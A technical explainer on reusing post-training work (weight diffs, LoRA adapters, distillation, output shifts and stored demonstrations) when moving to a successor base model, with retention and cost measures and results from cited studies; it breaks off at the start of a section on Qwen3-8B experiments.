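# Carrying post-training improvements over to the next base model

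## Base models, post-training and what it means for an improvement to carry over

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, they train a network to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant or an agent, using example answers, human preferences and automatically graded tasks. Every so often, a developer replaces the base model with a better one, the successor base, and has to decide what to do with the work done to improve the old one. Some of that work may help the successor without changes, some may help a little, and the developer may have to redo the rest. Carryover means taking something made to improve an earlier model and reusing it on a successor base.

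If post-training improvements carry over, developers of each new generation of models can build on all the earlier work instead of spending part of their effort regaining lost improvements. Whether they carry over affects both a laboratory's budget and forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware.

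Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during the season than they do from a new chassis. The analogy does not address how much of last season's aerodynamic work fits this year's car.

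### How developers make a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed layout called its architecture. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely.

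*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models released with their development history, describes the whole sequence. The team pretrained the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it generated by other models. Pretraining took most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge.

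A base model is not yet much use to most people. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. The model contains the knowledge, but nobody has yet trained it to answer.

Mid-training continues the same next-token training on a smaller, more selective body of text. The K2-Horizon team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, extended the model's context window to 512,000 tokens, and shifted the mix towards reasoning, code and records of agents at work. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no widely agreed definition, while *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. It is simplest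 to count mid-training as the end of pretraining, so that "base model" means the model after mid-training.

That boundary is not strict, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instruction data and reasoning traces (written records of the steps towards an answer) to mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. So text that a developer wrote to post-train one model can end up in the training data of the next base model.

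Post-training traditionally starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss is computed only on the answer tokens. According to Lambert, early recipes used around 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

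Preference training deals with qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the original method, the developer trains a reward model on those choices, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the language model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some later methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, train on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

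Reinforcement learning can also run on tasks whose results a program can check. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, define the environment as what the model can do and what its actions affect, for instance a copy of a code repository with an operating system and tools. They define the task as a prompt, such as a request to fix a bug, together with a grader, which in this case runs the tests and checks whether they pass. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make what the successful attempts did more likely. Because the model learns from differences between attempts, it learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails or every attempt passes. The value of a task therefore depends on which model is attempting it.

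Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

Post-training recipes (the ordered stages, data and settings) do not always follow that order. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, trained five specialists for areas such as search and tool use, and merged their weights into one model. The team did supervised fine-tuning only after the merge, to fix gaps found in testing.

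Finally, the scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround a model and turn it into an agent. Developers can build one without training a model.

Redoing post-training has taken much less computing than making a new base. According to Lambert, post-training DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made reinforcement learning on checkable tasks popular, took about 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base. He adds that post-training has grown dramatically since. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. These figures don't include the work of the people who wrote the examples, judged the answers and built the tasks.

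### What each stage leaves behind

Post-training leaves a developer with a finished model and other material that could, in principle, be reused.

| Stage | What the developer still has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | Base weights, saved at many points; filtered text; the tokenizer; data-processing code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers and reasoning traces; the change in the weights |
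| Preference training | Judgements on pairs of answers; the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | Environments, tasks and graders; records of successful attempts; specialist models that could act as teachers |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, control code |
| All of them | Training code, settings, logs, and people who know what went wrong last time |

The K2-Horizon release includes 380 saved checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 runs and 17 code repositories. For the mid-training and post-training data, the team points to the programs that generate it. A developer can rerun these programs with a stronger model to generate new data.

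*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides this stock into symbolic and trained artifacts, a distinction that helps in thinking about reuse. An engineer can work out how symbolic artifacts such as prompts and training scripts behave by reading them, but the behaviour of trained artifacts is stored in learned numbers that nobody can interpret by reading. Trained artifacts include adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the base model's own weights stay fixed. They also include the diff vector, which *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) defines as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights of the same model.

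An adapter depends on its exact base model, and a symbolic improvement such as a prompt may also fail to carry over. Anyone can copy a prompt to a new model, but it may not work there if it depends on the way the old model formats its output. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems are full of dependencies that no software tool records.

Know-how is likewise partly general, such as knowing which bugs ruin a training run without being noticed, and partly specific to one base model. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so they had to run several experiments to find the best settings for a given base model. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, side by side.

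### Three kinds of successor

How much of the stock is reusable depends a good deal on where the successor base comes from.

The mildest case is a continued base, in which the developer pretrains the old base weights further. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, did this with a family of open Swiss models, training the 8-billion-parameter version on about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion version on about 2 trillion. They kept the architecture but enlarged the vocabulary from 131,072 to 266,440 entries to make room for images and sound. They placed the new entries after the old ones, so most weights in the new model correspond directly to weights in the old one. Post-training followed, beginning with supervised fine-tuning. A developer can also start from another company's weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model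 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a mix dominated by code, to prepare it for reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

A rerun keeps the architecture and starts again from random weights. Every old weight tensor has a counterpart of the same shape, but the two runs learn their values separately, so a number in a given position need not have the same function in both. Clean examples are hard to find, presumably because a team that pays for a new pretraining run wants to change other things too. Olmo 3 comes close. Ettinger and colleagues kept OLMo 2's tokenizer and largely the same settings, but they doubled the pretraining context window to 8,192 tokens and restricted how far back most layers can attend. Qwen2.5 may be another example. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), it has the same architecture as Qwen2, and the pretraining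 text grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens.

When a developer redesigns a model by changing its size, architecture or tokenizer, many of the old weights have no counterpart in the new one. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes one such redesign in detail. The new model has 250 billion parameters, up from 102 billion in its predecessor, and a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Upstage copied only the weights that still matched, 5.69 billion of them, or about 2.3% of the new model. These included the weights that represent individual tokens, because the two vocabularies are identical, but not most of the experts, because 128 old ones cannot be mapped one-to-one onto 320 new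 ones. Upstage was copying base weights, but a weight change made in post-training faces the same obstacle.

A redesigned model can still reuse much from its predecessor besides the weights. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch with more experts and a new attention design, but *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model kept A.X K1's tokenizer unchanged and largely reused its data-processing pipeline.

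Some models don't fit neatly into one of these cases. The Ministral 3 models count as redesigns by size because they are smaller than their parent, Mistral Small 3.1, but their developer made them by removing parts of the parent and training what remained to imitate the original.

The shape of the network matters less for text, judgements and tasks. A new tokenizer can easily split old example answers into tokens. But the old material may not suit the new model. For instance, answers written to improve a weaker model may not improve a stronger one.

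### Retention and cost

"It carried over" can mean that the item still works or that reusing it saved money. One can be true without the other, so each needs its own number.

Retention is a new base model's gain from a carried-over item divided by its gain from the same item made afresh for it. Calculating it takes three scores on the same test: B for the new base model without the item, C for the model with the carried-over item, and F for the model with the item made afresh. Retention is then (C − B) / (F − B).

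retention = (C − B) / (F − B)

With scores of 40, 70 and 80, retention is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that reuse did as well as redoing the work, and 0 means that it had no effect. Retention is negative when the old item lowers the score, and it can exceed 1 if the original makers put in more effort than those who redid the work.

Retention is sensitive to the choice of B. For example, a raw base might score 5 because it does not answer in the required format. If the carried item brings it to 60 and fresh training brings it to 70, retention is 55/65, or about 0.85. If the same base first gets a little fine-tuning on format, so that it starts at 55, and the other two scores stay the same, retention drops to 5/15, or about 0.33. Most of the apparent carryover was the model learning to answer in the required format. For an item that enters late in a recipe, B should therefore be the new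 base's score after the earlier stages.

Beating the old model is weak evidence that an improvement carried over, because a stronger base can do that without the improvement. When F and B are only a point or two apart, noise in the test can make the ratio unreliable.

The second measure is the cost ratio, which is the cost of reusing the item divided by the cost of redoing it. A lower ratio is better. Both costs should include computing, labour and the checks needed to trust the result. The figures below are invented, with B at 40 and F at 80 throughout.

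| Invented item | C | Retention | Cost of reuse | Cost of redoing | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well, saves little | 76 | 0.90 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.90 |
| Works poorly, costs almost nothing | 50 | 0.25 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Works well and saves a lot | 72 | 0.80 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.10 |

The item in the top row retains the largest share of its gain and saves a tenth of the cost. The item in the middle row recovers only a quarter of the gain, but it costs $1,000 per point, compared with $25,000 per point for fresh training. A developer in a hurry might well use it and do the fresh training later.

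The cost ratio can be high at real prices. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000, and the article cites an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, of about $2,400 in computing to train on each one. Reusing a task saves its purchase price, but the developer must still pay for the computing. The cost ratio is therefore roughly 0.55 for an expensive task and 0.92 for a cheap one, even if the old task needs no repair.

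Retention is also hard to measure in practice. A developer who reuses something to avoid redoing it has little reason to produce the fresh version too, and without the fresh version there is no F. If the item went into mid-training, B is also missing unless someone trains a second base without the item. Ordinary development will therefore seldom provide all the values the ratio needs, and most measurements have to come from experiments designed to produce them.

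## Copying weight changes, adapters and output shifts onto a new base

The most direct way to reuse post-training is to copy the change it made to the weights. The developer adds the old model's diff vector, or diff for short, to the new base:

new model = new base weights + (old tuned weights − old base weights)

Copying weight changes onto a new base requires no further training and no access to the original training data. The two bases must have the same shape, so the method suits a new base made by continuing or rerunning the old one's pretraining, but fails on most redesigned models. It also assumes that post-training the new base would change its weights in much the same way as it changed the old base's.

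### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta released each version as a base model and a post-trained model called Instruct. Lin's team subtracted the weights of the 3.0 base from those of 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the 3.1 base.

| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base plus 3.0 diff | 3.1 Instruct | 3.0 Instruct |
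|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

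On IFEval, the copied diff did slightly better than Meta's own post-training of Llama 3.1. On MATH, it raised the new base's score by only 10.6 points, compared with 31.0 for Meta's post-training. On MMLU, it slightly lowered the base's score.

Nearly all of the MATH gain from Llama 3.0's post-training carried over to Llama 3.1. That post-training raised Llama 3.0's own score by 11.5 points, from 17.3 to 28.8 (last column), and the diff raised the new base's score by 10.6. The ratio of 0.34 understates retention because it uses 3.1 Instruct as the reference, and Meta improved its recipe between the two versions. The MMLU loss also carried over. Post-training lowered Llama 3.0's score on that test by 1.8 points, and the diff lowered the new base's score by 1.7.

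Lin's team also ran the transfer backwards, adding the 3.1 diff to the 3.0 base. MATH rose by 27.4 points, compared with 31.0 when the diff is added to its own base. GSM8K rose by 27.2 points against 29.9, and IFEval by 42.1 against 44.1, but GPQA rose by only 3.6 against 9.4. The transfer therefore probably lost around a tenth of the gain in mathematics and instruction-following, and most of the gap on MATH comes from Meta's better recipe.

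This was an easy upgrade, though, because the two bases score within two points of each other on all six tests. Developers usually hope for a bigger improvement when they replace a base.

Gains from reinforcement learning also transferred. Tülu 3's developers trained Llama 3.1 in three steps, and Lin's team added the accumulated diff after each step to the Llama 3.0 base. Its GSM8K score rose from 55.6 to 71.8 with the diff from supervised fine-tuning, to 81.1 when the diff also included preference training, and to 85.1 when it also included reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The original Tülu models scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9 after the same steps.

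A smaller team is more likely to have a diff for one language or one subject. To test this case, Lin's team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on roughly 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each diff to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already been post-trained. On a translated version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2 and the Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala did not improve (33.0 to 32.3), because Llama 3.1 was already better at it than the fine-tuned 3.0 model.

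### Five checkpoints of one model

F, the score of the item made afresh, is a fair value only if every base is trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues did this with five saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, treating each as a separate version. M1, M2 and M3 come from pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into mid-training, when the developers switched to better web text and more science and mathematics. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all five on up to 220,000 mathematics examples and tried each diff on the other four checkpoints.

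M5 scores 65.5 on GSM8K with no fine-tuning and 75.5 after its own fine-tuning. With M4's diff instead, it scores 77.1, so retention is (77.1 − 65.5) / (75.5 − 65.5), or 1.16. With M3's diff it scores 70.3, and retention is 0.48. With M1's diff it scores 19.6, far below its score with no fine-tuning. The table gives the GSM8K retention for every move from an earlier checkpoint to a later one.

| Source of the diff | Onto M2 | Onto M3 | Onto M4 | Onto M5 |
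|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −3.30 | −4.59 |
| M2 | | 0.43 | −3.45 | −4.82 |
| M3 | | | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| M4 | | | | 1.16 |

The 1.16 is best read as about 1, since GSM8K has some 1,300 questions and a lead of 1.6 points could be luck. The collapse also looks milder on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the diffs from M1 and M2 leave M5 only one or two points below its untrained score.

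The number of steps between two checkpoints does not predict how well a diff transfers. M1 and M3 are 629,000 steps apart, yet M1's diff helps M3 a little. M5 is only 12,000 steps beyond M3, but the same diff badly hurts its GSM8K performance. The obvious change between M3 and M5 is the switch to mid-training data, which also raised the base model's GSM8K score before post-training from 24.4 to 64.5.

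Lin's team concludes that stronger bases make better use of a copied diff. That may be true, but the strong checkpoints in this series are also closer together. M4 and M5 are only 6,000 steps apart, while M1 and M2 are 300,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from strength rather than closeness.

Some skills also transfer better than others. When Lin's team added the diff from OLMo 2's full post-training to M3, IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished model's 75.6. GSM8K rose from 24.4 to 40.2, while the finished model scores 85.3. Part of that gap must be mathematics that M3 had not yet learned, since mid-training came later. A copied diff can make a base follow instructions even when it lacks the underlying knowledge, but it can't supply all of that knowledge. The diff produced almost no improvement on a very early checkpoint that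 was still answering at chance.

### Why closeness matters

Lin's team explains the pattern by linear mode connectivity. Take two sets of weights, a and b, and build models along the straight line between them:

weights(λ) = (1 − λ)a + λb, with λ running from 0 to 1

Models a and b are linearly connected if every model on the line between them works about as well as they do. If performance collapses somewhere along the line, a barrier separates them. Error is often pictured as height in a landscape, where connected models lie in the same valley with no hill on the straight path between them.

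A diff adds the same changes to the weights of any base it is applied to, but the effect depends on the base. For a small diff, the change in the model's output is roughly the change in each weight multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight, summed over all the weights. These sensitivities depend on the base's own weights. Two bases in the same valley of the loss landscape tend to have similar sensitivities, so the same diff has similar effects on both. If the bases are further apart, a diff that improved arithmetic in one may disrupt computations that the other relies on.

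This explanation is plausible, and it fits the split of the checkpoints into two groups, M1 to M3 and M4 to M5. But Lin's team infers it from which diffs helped which checkpoints, and does not report scores for models interpolated between them. M3 doesn't fit a strict version of the idea well, because it belongs to the first group but its diff still partly works on the second. Developers therefore have no threshold for telling in advance when two bases are too far apart. This may not matter much, since trying the diff and running the tests takes little compute.

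### The diff as a head start

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints after adding the diffs, and even diffs that had worked badly on their own then did surprisingly little harm. M5 with M1's diff scored 19.6 on GSM8K before this fine-tuning and 78.6 after it. With the diffs from M2, M3 and M4, it ended at 78.7, 78.8 and 77.2. All four final scores were above the 75.5 that M5 reached by ordinary fine-tuning. The model also improved faster when training started from the combined weights. On three kinds of test that the fine-tuning data did not target, the results were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

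Some of the gain may come from extra training. The team fine-tuned for 30,000 steps of eight examples each, a little more than one pass through the data. A model that starts with an old diff and then gets its own fine-tuning has in effect benefited from two passes. The training curves suggest this isn't the full explanation, since the recycled models also reach a higher peak, but a fresh run of twice the length would have been a better comparison.

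The team then turned this into a routine for a developer who releases new bases regularly:

1. Fine-tune the first base and take the diff.
2. When a new base arrives, add the latest diff to it and fine-tune the sum.
3. Subtract the new base from the result, which gives a new diff that contains whatever survived from earlier rounds.
4. Carry that diff to the next base and repeat.

| GSM8K score | M3 | M4 | M5 |
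|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned afresh | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Previous version's own diff added, then fine-tuned | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Diff from the whole chain added, then fine-tuned | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The chain gave M3 4.3 points more than the previous version's diff alone, but that advantage was gone by M4 and M5. M5 already reached 77.1 with M4's diff and no further training. Every round used the same mathematics examples, so there was little new to accumulate. The routine has not been tested on a series in which each generation adds different training.

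### Adapters on an updated base

Many people who customise a model train only an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix W as two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. In *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a LoRA adapter for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes. If the new base has the same shape, the old adapter file can be loaded onto it directly. This adds the old change to the new weights, as copying a diff vector does, and carries the same risk.

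Reports on how well this works disagree. *PortLLM* (2024) presents it as a way to keep a customised model up to date without retraining. It argues that the patch a developer would train for the new base equals the old patch plus correction terms small enough to drop. On Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, the old patches gave results comparable to fresh fine-tuning and sometimes better. Gu, Fu and colleagues, in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, find instead that adapters often perform much worse when the base changes.

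The kind of update probably explains much of this. *PortLLM* updated the base model by training it on instruction datasets such as OpenOrca and AlpacaGPT4, which are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a real round of further pretraining. *ReLoRA* (2026) continues the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B and finds that how well a copied adapter works depends on the kind of update. If further pretraining changes the internal representations that a task relies on, the adapter is correcting representations that differ from the ones it was trained on.

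Phones are a practical case for moving adapters to a new base. Chen and colleagues note that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and that Apple's documentation ties each adapter to one version. Their main test uses the film-tagging histories of 19 people from a public benchmark. They train an adapter for each person to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. Each one starts as a general tagging adapter, which a phone maker could ship to everyone, and is then trained on the person's own choices.

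One update is a refresh from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which keeps the architecture and vocabulary but changes the weights through further training. The old adapters load without errors, but accuracy falls from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 18 of the 19 people get a worse model. 23% of previously correct answers become wrong. The general adapter is the baseline (44.5%) and an adapter retrained on the person's labels is the fresh version (58.3%), so retention is 7.1/13.8, or 0.51.

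The copied adapter was also a poor starting point for retraining, leaving models 1.0 point worse than starting from the general adapter. This only appears to contradict Lin's result, because the comparisons differ. Lin's alternative was a base with no task training, and there were 220,000 examples to make up for a bad start. Here the general adapter had already been trained to tag films, and each person had at most a couple of hundred examples.

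### Repairing the weights

Several methods try to adjust an old diff or adapter before adding it. They differ in what they assume has gone wrong.

The first problem with copying a weight diff onto a base retrained from new random weights is that the neurons may be in a different order. Take two consecutive layers that compute W₂·f(W₁x), where f acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons between them with a permutation P changes W₁ to PW₁ and W₂ to W₂Pᵀ, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Two training runs can therefore learn similar functions but store them in different positions, so adding a diff from one run to the other position by position changes the wrong neurons.

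To re-align the neurons, we find the shuffle that best matches the old base to the new one and apply it to the diff. In the example above, we multiply the change to W₁ by P on the left and the change to W₂ by Pᵀ on the right. TransFusion, a 2025 method that Chen and colleagues list among the ways of aligning two networks, applies this idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers complicate the search because their attention layers divide the work among parallel units called heads, and a shuffle has to keep each head intact. The search runs once per pair of bases, so it takes little compute compared with training. A shuffle can correct for the order of neurons, but it can't produce a match for a feature that the new base has learned and the old one lacked.

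When the number of layers changes as well, the developer has to decide which old layer corresponds to which new one. *LoRASuite* computes a transfer matrix from the known weights of both models, pairs layers by how similar their internal representations are (measured by centered kernel alignment), and pairs attention heads by cosine similarity. It then translates the adapter through those pairings and fine-tunes it briefly to make it numerically stable, so the developer still needs some labelled data.

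Chen and colleagues tried the mapping on the upgrade from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The mapped adapter scored 8.9% on film tagging, while the new base scored 26.3% with no adapter. Fine-tuning the mapped adapter on up to 100 labelled examples raised its score to 26.2%. The published code does not support this pair of models, so they rebuilt the method from its equations, and the mapped updates came out unusually large. The result is weak evidence against the method in the settings it was designed for, but it suggests that the mapping is fragile. A cruder approach, copying only the parts of the old adapter that still fit, raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

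Gu and colleagues' method, Trans-PEFT, changes how an adapter is first trained so that it keeps working after the base model changes. If that works, adapters need no further work at each update, which is attractive for a company with thousands of them. But developers have to use the method before the update arrives, so it doesn't help with adapters already trained the ordinary way.

### Carrying the behaviour and leaving the weights behind

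Repair can only do so much for an adapter moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, because much of it has no counterpart in the new model. In the smaller model that Chen and colleagues studied, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, three in every four attention layers were replaced with a different kind, and the vocabulary grew from 151,936 to 248,320 entries and was renumbered.

Their system, Heirloom, copies the old customised model's behaviour instead of its weights. The phone runs the old model over the person's stored film descriptions and records the probability it gives to each of the 15 tags. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities, so it never has to hold both models in memory at once. For 128 films, the record takes up less than 4 kilobytes. Because only the tag probabilities have to match, the two models can have different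 vocabularies. The phone also doesn't need the person's original tags, which it may have deleted for privacy.

| Film tagging, accuracy in % | General adapter only (B) | Carried over (C) | Retrained on the person's labels (F) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B refresh, old adapter copied | 44.5 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B refresh, Heirloom | 44.5 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, Heirloom | 38.9 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 0.97 |
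| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, Heirloom | 46.7 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, Heirloom | 43.3 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 0.96 |

These ratios depend on how well the retrained model used for comparison is tuned. Chen and colleagues searched for good retraining settings on each new base. When they reused the old base's settings instead, retraining on the 4-billion-parameter upgrade scored only about 53.8%, and Heirloom's retention measured against that score would be 1.8. Comparing a reuse method with a poorly tuned retraining run can therefore make even a weak method seem to transfer well.

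A control experiment shows that the gain comes from using the personal adapter as the teacher. When the general adapter replaced it, with the same films, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the pre-upgrade model. Training only on the tag the old model rated most probable, instead of on its full set of probabilities, lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points. Chen and Zhang's *UpgradeBench* (2026), a benchmark for upgrading fine-tuned models across Qwen generations, uses this single-tag approach.

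Retention is lower for headline writing, at about 0.61 on both Qwen upgrades, scored by overlap with the person's own headlines. The old model writes a headline for each stored article, and the new model learns to reproduce it. A written headline contains less information about the old model than 15 probabilities do, and the retrained models had learned from the person's real headlines. Retention for predicting product ratings falls in between, at 0.80 with 128 stored reviews and 0.95 with all 450.

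Heirloom removes the need to keep labels or collect them again, but it saves no computing compared with retraining. On a OnePlus 15 phone, the larger Qwen upgrade took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery, while retraining with labels took 10 minutes and used 5.3%. For the smaller upgrade, the two methods took about the same time. If the phone has kept neither labels nor films, it can use public descriptions or have the new base write some, which uses 60% to 69% of a battery charge and lowers accuracy slightly.

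### Adding the shift in the outputs

There is a counterpart to the diff vector that works on a model's outputs. Post-training changes the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, and the developer can measure the change by running the old base and the old tuned model on the same text. Adding it to the new base's output gives

log p(token) = log p_new base(token) + [log p_old tuned(token) − log p_old base(token)] − log Z

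where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, each of the new base's probabilities is multiplied by the factor by which post-training had changed it in the old model. Two methods from 2023 and 2024, emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning, made this idea well known. Their main use was to lend the post-training of a small model to a much larger base.

Take Lambert's question about the capital of France, and suppose that only three first words are possible. The numbers are invented.

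| First word | Old base | Old tuned model | Factor | New base | New base after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" (starts another question) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| "Paris" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The new base would probably have continued with another question. The shift makes it answer, and the developer has not changed a single weight.

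The models can differ in size, depth and architecture because the formula uses only their outputs. They must share a tokenizer, because the sum only makes sense if token 5,000 is the same piece of text in all three. This rules out the move from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. The method would work for some redesigns where a weight diff can't be applied, such as Upstage's Solar Open 2 and SK Telecom's A.X K2, each of which kept its predecessor's vocabulary. A developer could also try to match probabilities across vocabularies by rank. Chen and colleagues added a training signal of that kind to Heirloom's headline task and saw no clear improvement.

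The main reason to hesitate over output shifts is the extra computation they need on every request. A developer adds a weight diff once, and the resulting model takes no extra computation to run. With an output shift, the new base and both old models have to process every token. If all three are the same size, this roughly triples the computation for as long as the service runs. If the old models are each a tenth the size of the new one, it adds about 20%, which some developers might accept. The old models also have to stay in memory. Finally, the shift can only carry over what the old model learned in post-training, so it won't supply any better way of solving a problem that the new base could learn.

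### Larger models and longer tasks

The evidence on copying weights comes from small models. Lin's team used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, *PortLLM* went up to 9 billion, and the phone models had about 4 billion at most. Leading developers train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and many of those are mixtures of experts. In a mixture of experts, a small component called the router assigns each token to certain experts, and further pretraining can change those assignments. A weight change copied to one expert would then affect tokens it wasn't trained on. The experiments above don't test this.

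They also use short tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or tagging a film, where a slightly damaged model loses only a few points. The same damage can matter more to an agent that works through hundreds of steps. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes a 200-step task in about 82% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes in about 37%. A transfer that looks nearly perfect on GSM8K could therefore still make an agent much less reliable.

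Adding weight changes together works at large scale when they share a base. The K2-Horizon team merged five specialists this way in its model with 375 billion parameters. That doesn't show that such changes can be moved to a different base of that size. Repeating Lin's checkpoint test on a large model could test this, with K2-Horizon's published checkpoints as the bases. Adding the diffs would take little compute, and most of the compute would go to post-training each checkpoint afresh.

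## Reusing demonstrations, reasoning traces and older models as teachers

Text carries over more easily than anything else that post-training produces. Any tokenizer can split a stored answer and any model can train on it, so the text stays usable even after a redesign that makes a weight diff useless. A developer with a million example answers can train the next base model on them as soon as it is ready, paying only for compute.

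The text can still lose value, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of one exact wording. If the new model would have written the same solution differently, training changes the model a lot while teaching it little, and those changes can damage skills it already had.

### How correct answers can do damage

For a prompt x and a stored answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is

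loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token the model already gives a high probability adds almost nothing to the loss, while an unlikely token adds a lot. Training lowers the loss by raising each token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. The gradient on that logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the least likely tokens get the strongest upward push, whether or not they matter to the solution.

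*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows two models working on the same programming puzzle. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B begins with "We need to solve a problem", and Qwen3-8B begins with "Okay, let's see". Suppose a developer trains Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS-120B's text. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token in the training text | Qwen3-8B's probability | Loss (−log p) | Push (1 − p) |
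|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay", its own usual opening | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "We", the other model's opening | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| A correct step that it often misses | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

Only the last token would improve the model's programming. If a passage contains three unfamiliar phrasings like "We" and one useful step, the phrasings account for about four-fifths of the total training update. Training the model to produce them changes weights that other tasks also use, so a change of style can reduce the model's skill.

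Researchers call text on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. A predecessor's traces are off-policy for the successor, even when the same company built both models.

### Two experiments on Qwen3-8B

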